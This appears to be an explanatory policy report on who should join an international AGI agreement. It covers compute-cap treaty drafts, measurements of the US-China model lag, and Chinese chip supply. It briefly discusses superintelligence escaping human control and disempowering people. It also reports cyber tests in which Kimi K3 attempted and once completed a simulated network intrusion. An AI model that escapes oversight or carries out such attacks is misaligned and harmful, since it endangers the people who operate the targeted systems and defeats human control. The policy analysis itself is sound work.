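# Whether China and other states should be part of an agreement on developing AGI, and who else might build it

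## What an agreement on AGI would cover, and why its membership is disputed

Under an agreement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), states would limit, slow or jointly supervise the development of AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. No such treaty was in force in early December 2026, though researchers have written drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt that could last decades. American companies build the strongest models, so an agreement without the United States would limit very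 little. People disagree about whether China should be included and how many other states have to join.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that would complicate a treaty. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, worked without a shared definition. Their editors found that most contributors had in mind a system that performs valuable or important tasks at or above human level, over a general range of work, with some autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used a definition that is easier to test, an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult on the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Their standard omits autonomy and requires parity on every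 ability, so a system with one serious weakness fails. The systems they tested in 2025 did not meet the standard; they had extensive knowledge but stored long-term memories badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses this case to show that the success of a claim to have built AGI can depend on the definition chosen. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most current definitions, partly on the ground that a definition should be measurable.

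Two governments could therefore sign a ban on AGI and then disagree over whether a given model falls under it. Both drafts avoid this problem by limiting compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*.

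The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. Because that set changes, a rule about "frontier models" needs someone to decide which models qualify. In the United States, that is the National Security Agency, an intelligence service. A June 2026 order has it judge new models against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. It is hard to imagine Beijing letting a secret American benchmark determine its own obligations.

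Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding that this makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. Open weights also make the distinction between members and non-members of an agreement less clear, because a company in a signatory state can make its model available to every other state by publishing the weights.

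Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints a nearly identical tentative definition, which covers "virtually all domains of interest". Much of the concern about AGI is about what might follow it. AGI that could automate AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, so they would halt development before that sort of AGI exists.

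### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Since the autumn of 2026, nearly the same words have also had a much wider meaning. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in statutes and older documents. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* quotes his earlier remark to the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one. The statutory definition, in U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, so "Super Intelligence" includes spam filters.

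The ambiguity could lead a foreign negotiator to assume that two different texts are about the same thing, and so to misread American policy badly. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for frontier models, and it forbids nobody to build superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the researchers' sense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

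The official meaning may still change. The president's science adviser had until late November to send him a proposed statutory definition. The White House does not have to publish it, and only Congress could enact it. On 28 November Trump claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* pointed out that he did not say for whom. Spelling can help distinguish the official meaning from the researchers' one, since researchers usually write "superintelligence" as one word and the order writes it as two.

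### What a state would give up

A state that joined would lose some freedom to train large models and do research, and some secrecy about both. How much it would lose depends on the agreement's design. The draft by Scher and colleagues is at the strict end.

One proposed agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is about a hundredth of what the largest runs of 2025 used. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would prohibit training even that model again. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A milder agreement could set the ceiling much higher, or settle for pacing, which means deliberately slowing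 frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

But a limit on compute becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding better algorithms. On the historical trend, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so after two years a run at the legal limit would achieve what previously took nine times as much compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect, and would use interviews and whistleblower programmes to check compliance. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that nothing less would work here.

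Secrecy may be the hardest of the three to give up. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe. But civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their contribution to Kreps and colleagues, so an inspector who wants to know what a data centre is doing has to see military and commercial secrets. They conclude that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information, but think the risk is worth taking.

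Some states would give up more than others under an agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan cedes the American lead, costs industry and financial markets money, and makes everyone forgo useful AI. A state behind the frontier gives up less when it signs, although it also gives up the chance to overtake the leader.

### Two dangers, and whom each would bind

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence that escaped control in one country could disempower or kill people everywhere. If so, an agreement has to bind everyone able to build such a system, because one careless developer who carried on would still endanger everyone even if the cautious ones stopped.

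The strength of this argument depends on how likely any one project is to end in disaster. Suppose that three developers each run an independent risk *p*, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. If *p* is 95%, getting two of the three to stop lowers the total risk from 99.99% to 95%, which at best delays disaster. If *p* is 10%, the same partial agreement lowers it from 27% to 10%, a worthwhile reduction. These figures are only illustrative, and a real holdout (a state that stays outside the agreement or leaves it) might be more reckless than the states that signed. Still, someone who expects disaster has a much stronger reason to demand that everybody join than someone who thinks it merely possible. Experts disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome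 at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

The other danger is that a rival builds AGI first, keeps it under control, and uses it to dominate. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026. Scher and colleagues accept much of this, since they think a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted could give those makers unrivalled economic, military and technological power. A government that fears this outcome most would see restraint as helping its rival, which could gain ground with each month of delay and would gain the most if it signed an agreement and then cheated.

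James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, gives the best reason to doubt that losing the race would be so terrible. He argues that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons, because nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery. Even a state with an enormous AGI-driven advantage therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This should reassure the United States and China more than South Korea or Japan, which have no nuclear weapons of their own. It also assumes that leaders share Fearon's view. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, so a government that expected a rival to neutralise its deterrent might attack first even if it was mistaken.

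Miles Brundage argues that fear of dominance makes loss of control more likely, because rivalry pushes companies and states to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. She sees the risk in a long, uncertain period before AGI in which each side guesses at the other's abilities. If she is right, an agreement that slowed development without making it more transparent could do harm.

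If China would sign a treaty and inspectors could tell whether it complied, people worried about loss of control and people worried about Chinese dominance would both have reason to include it. The two groups disagree when compliance is in doubt. Those who mainly fear loss of control have reason to keep bargaining, because the danger remains whoever wins a race, while those who mainly fear dominance have reason to keep building, perhaps within a US-led coalition of allies who coordinate with each other and try to stay ahead.

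### Who could build it, and when

Neither argument can settle which states should sign until we know who could build AGI. A state whose developers could reach AGI while an agreement is in force can defeat it by staying out. States with no such prospect may still matter for other reasons, for instance because they make chips.

The leading developers are private companies, most of them American or Chinese. In September 2026, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* counted Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the important Chinese ones. Governments elsewhere are now funding development too. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a frontier project from 2027, with the leading Chinese open-source models as its target. Governments in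 Japan, India, Europe and the Middle East are also funding home-grown models, according to 김 (2026) in ZDNet Korea's *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*. The United States also has a state programme, the Genesis Mission, which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as a national effort to speed up science with AI.

| Where | Leading developers | What the state is doing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Genesis Mission, under the Department of Energy |
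| China | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Policy of faster AI development and technological self-reliance |
| Europe | Mistral AI (France) | Public funding for European models |
| South Korea | Companies competing in a national model project | State-backed frontier project from 2027 |
| Japan, India, Middle East | Smaller developers, such as India's Soket AI | Public funding for national models |

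An actor's inclusion in the table is not evidence that it could build AGI, and any assessment of who could will go out of date. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An agreement meant to last for decades would have to deal with developers that do not yet exist.

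As the compute needed for a given ability falls, more developers can build models that have it. If the threefold yearly decline continued, a model as capable as those that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028, which is roughly what DeepSeek used for R1. Followers can also learn from leaders by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September, American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this illicitly and on a large scale, and Beijing rejected the charge. Governments also have a political reason to want their own models. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that foreign users depend on Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government for access to the best models, and that Washington temporarily banned one of them.

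The leading models keep improving, so a developer can get closer to AGI and still fall further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026 but ninth by September, because American companies had released stronger models. If an agreement is meant to prevent loss of control, its drafters have to watch the absolute level of ability, since a dangerous system stays dangerous when a better one exists. Drafters who want to prevent dominance care about how long a follower would need to match the leader. The two groups could therefore disagree about which states have to sign, even if they agree on the facts.

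## Measuring how far Chinese developers are behind

In 2026, most researchers who measured the lag in months put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Newspapers also quoted gaps of 2.7%, 3% and 6%, which make the two countries look nearly level. The size of the lead matters to an agreement because it limits how long American developers could slow down on their own before a Chinese developer passed them, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

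### How to count a lag in months

To compute a lag, an analyst finds the date when the leader's best model was about as good as the follower's best model is now, and counts the time since then. This requires rating every model on a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

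Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch's data of 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scores 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scores 158.6. On its release day, Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind if we count from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last frontier model it outscores, or 4.4 months if we count from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first that outscores it.

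The uncertainty is larger than that difference. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, it would score below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the lag would be just over seven months. At the top, it would score above GPT-5.4 Pro, and the lag would be under three months. The American scores are uncertain too, so when one new model appears to cut the lag by a month or two, the change may not be real.

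The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops, so a Chinese model looks most impressive on the day it launches. By 1 September, no Chinese model in Epoch's data had beaten Kimi K3, and the lag had grown from 4.4 months to almost six.

An average over many days avoids this problem. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for each day since 2023, treating models within one index point as equal. It found that China trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The data stop in December 2025, so the average leaves out Kimi K3 and all other models from 2026.

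All of these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. On scaling01's trend lines, the backward-looking gap is about six months, but Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until around March 2027, 11 months after its launch. Someone planning a pause needs the forward-looking number, but it is a forecast and therefore much less reliable.

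### Eight points, and four months or seven

Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. People often use this as a proxy for China's lag, because Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their leading models. Exceptions include Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offered only through its own servers. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the average gap was 8 index points, which Epoch converted to a lag of four months.

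Those numbers seem inconsistent. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points should take about seven months. Epoch also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from a statistical choice that favours open models. Because every score is an estimate, Epoch resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the scores many times. If an open model beat an older frontier model in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up, even if its best-estimate score was still lower. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

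The remaining month probably arises because the frontier rises in steps, when companies release models, whereas dividing 8 points by 14 points a year assumes a smooth rise. Epoch counts from the last day before the frontier moved out of the follower's reach.

The followers may therefore have already matched frontier models released as recently as four months ago, but six months is the better estimate of how far behind they are. Epoch warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

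### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with test results that made it look about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026).

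CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The eight-month estimate comes from a trend figure based on 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted domains.

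On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260, each give or take 28. CAISI states that a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point lead multiplies them by 3^2.3, or about 12. This difference in ability is much easier to see on a hard test than on an easy one. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 92% of the time, but if V4 Pro already solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can add less than five percentage points.

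CAISI's results on individual benchmarks explain most of the disagreement with DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
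| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

In CAISI's own runs, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, which supports DeepSeek's claim. It fell well short on the last three tests in the table, which DeepSeek had left out of its report. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

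It is less clear why V4 Pro did so badly on those three. Its scores on public tests may overstate its ability, since developers cannot easily train on questions they have never seen. The two software tests fit that explanation, because V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public one and by 16 on the private one. But PortBench involves rewriting whole programs in another language, and V4 Pro may just be worse at long tasks.

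CAISI had found a similar pattern in earlier tests. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge exam (89.3% against 89.8%) but scored much lower on a set of hacking challenges (40% against 73.5%). Two months earlier, CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more.

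### A government grading its rival

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and there are good reasons to suspect this. The Commerce Department announced the first DeepSeek evaluation with a statement from its secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". Part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI. Outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. It also chose to give a fifth of the total weight to hacking, where Chinese models had already done badly.

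CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. If so, it could not have searched for tests that V4 Pro failed. But it could still have favoured kinds of test on which earlier Chinese models were weak, and nobody outside CAISI can check how it chose them.

Epoch's index is a better defence, because it comes from a private organisation and uses a different mix of benchmarks. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on it and GPT-5 scores 150, and CAISI also found that the two models perform about as well as each other. CAISI has also published results unfavourable to American companies, reporting that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

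So V4 Pro was probably about as good as an eight-month-old American model, but China was not necessarily eight months behind. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and it scores 151.0 on Epoch's index. No American model beat that score until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was only about five months behind. The two Chinese models are less than two index points apart, and their margins of error overlap. This small gap changes the estimated lag by about three months because the best American score hardly rose between August and November 2025.

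The Decoder also disputes CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, because the distance between the two countries has stayed roughly constant on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Part of this dispute may come from confusing points with months. When progress speeds up, a developer that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in points. The frontier, as measured by Epoch, rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by 14 a year afterwards. A seven-month lag would have equalled 3.5 points at the earlier rate and equals about 8 at the later one.

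### The Kimi K3 episode

In July 2026, Kimi K3 made many people think that China had caught up. Within hours of its launch, it led the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. Qian sees this as part of a wider pattern in which people in Washington keep believing that China is about to win, even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind.

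Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, while the list had no tests of hacking, biology or long documents and very little serious mathematics. Moonshot did not report results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

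The estimated gap also depended on the choice of index. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Agentic tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 does best, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's method relies less on hand-chosen weights and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so it is the better guide for a general comparison, although a company choosing a model for everyday office work might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

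A week after the launch, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results of a joint test of hacking ability. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

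The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the others because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare ability but doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do with those models.

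Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one run out of ten, it completed the whole attack on a simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Still, the American lead offers little reassurance to a drafter worried about misuse, since Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days.

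The joint test did not express the gap in months, but UK AISI had done so for earlier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched American models from February. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

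Models can be four to seven months behind the leading ones and still score less than half as high. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. A developer whose models had only matched the best ones from February would then be a short time behind but far less capable. UK AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

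### Gaps expressed as percentages

The figure most favourable to China comes from Stanford University's AI Index report for 2026, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead, based on a 39-point difference in Arena scores. Arena has people choose the better of two anonymous answers and turns their votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A 39-point lead gives odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to one, so people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

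That is a small lead, but the 2.7% is meaningless. It is 39 divided by a rating of about 1,450, and the rating has no true zero, so this is the same mistake as calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. The same votes would give a gap of nearly 9% if Arena had set its whole scale 1,000 points lower, or 1.6% if it had set the scale 1,000 points higher.

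The 56% is informative, but it measures which answers people prefer on whatever questions they happen to ask. Two models can both satisfy a user who wants a web page or a polite letter, even if only one could break into a company network.

Other percentages have similar problems. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%, again the lowest on record. If these percentages come from the share of questions that models answer correctly, they at least have a real zero. But the gap would still shrink as both countries' best models approached full marks, even if one remained far more capable than the other. Converting the percentages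 into months would also require knowing how fast the leader's score was rising.

### The standings in November 2026

By late November, American companies had pulled clearly ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Four months earlier, Kimi K3 had ranked third on the index.

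Stronger American releases account for some of this change, but Artificial Analysis had also revised its method in the preceding weeks. Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Without scores for July's models under the new method, we cannot tell how much of the 18-point gap comes from each cause.

Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate from Epoch that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is close to Epoch's long-run average, and it gives little reason to think the lag in months had changed much since 2023. The nine-month lag in the article's headline is a projection that assumes tighter controls on chips and distillation will hold Chinese developers back.

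### What no public test shows

All these measurements use models that were available to outsiders, and companies have better ones in-house. According to scaling01, who estimates Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index at 161, Anthropic's staff had access to the model from 24 February 2026. This may not have been the same version that Anthropic announced in April. If it was, Anthropic had a model at that level two months before the first public model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reached it on 23 April.

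This hardly changes Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, since GPT-5.4 Pro had publicly passed its level by early March. It matters more for judging how far ahead the United States is on a given day, because the strongest American model may be one that nobody outside the company has tested. American companies also do more thorough safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to their real lead.

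Outsiders know much less about what Chinese companies hold back. Foreign evaluators can closely examine most of the leading Chinese models because the developers publish them. CAISI, for example, ran V4 Pro on chips it rented, without needing DeepSeek's permission. If Chinese developers stopped publishing these models, foreign governments would lose much of this evidence. They would know even less about a model that a developer built for the Chinese state and never released.

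Benchmarks also test one copy of a model at a time. A country with more and better chips can run more copies, and run them faster, so two countries with equally good models could get very different amounts of work out of them. The government tests also did not directly measure how much each model speeds up AI research, which would be especially useful to know for AGI. One of the few relevant public results favours China. Kimi K3 was level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can make AI programs run efficiently on graphics chips.

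Finally, all of these lags come from a period when American developers were still advancing. Chinese developers could see which methods worked, and may have used distillation. A Chinese developer that was six months behind under those conditions would not necessarily reach the frontier six months into an American pause, or keep up the same pace once it had nobody ahead to learn from.

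## Estimating when a developer outside the United States could reach the frontier

If the lags of the past three years continue, a Chinese developer will match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in 2027. This projection assumes that Chinese developers keep the advantages that have let them follow so closely. In the autumn of 2026, the United States was trying to take away two of them, access to rented American chips and access to the outputs of American models.

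A follower also needs electricity, money, researchers and good algorithms, but these seem to hold China back less. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and anyone can read published research. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), insiders and analysts attributed the delays at Chinese companies to problems with chips and distillation. More money would not solve the chip problem, because Washington bans exports of Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Rubin, to China.

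### Chinese-made chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Epoch converts both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power on paper. By that measure, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which means Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the figure is only 6%. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

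The scarce part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch estimates that half of the Ascend chips made in 2026 use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Chinese factories supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 chips. Epoch assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026.

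Chinese memory production is growing, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these differences mean that Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would reach about 11%.

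SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese output. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. This is compatible with Epoch's forecast, because a processor die is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it means the forecast depends heavily on HBM supply. If Chinese companies learned to make HBM sooner than Epoch expects, Huawei might be able to raise its output quickly, although each chip would still be slow.

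Huawei can partly compensate for slow chips by wiring more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that such systems could in principle rival Nvidia's for training within one to three years, if we ignore cost and everything works. Those are big conditions, and building larger systems doesn't give China more chips. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch's research, that Huawei will "almost certainly not" close the gap and will probably remain about four years behind until 2030.

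National totals can mislead, though, because a single training run needs only a small part of them. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that rate, about 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs of 2025, in 90 days. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 has 27 times the computing power of those H100s. But China's chips are divided among many companies, which also need them to serve customers, and half of the 2026 Ascends are designed for reading users' prompts rather than for training. A government determined to concentrate its chips in one project could still attempt a very large run.

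Whether the training run would succeed is less certain. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek then optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, but the published evidence mostly concerns running the finished model, which is easier than training it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

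### Nvidia's chips in China

It is hard to find out how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies still get. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted 678,000 in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei. But Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) says Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in those months. Some chips are imported unofficially, which may explain part of the difference. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

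The best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering export applications for it case by case, and later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

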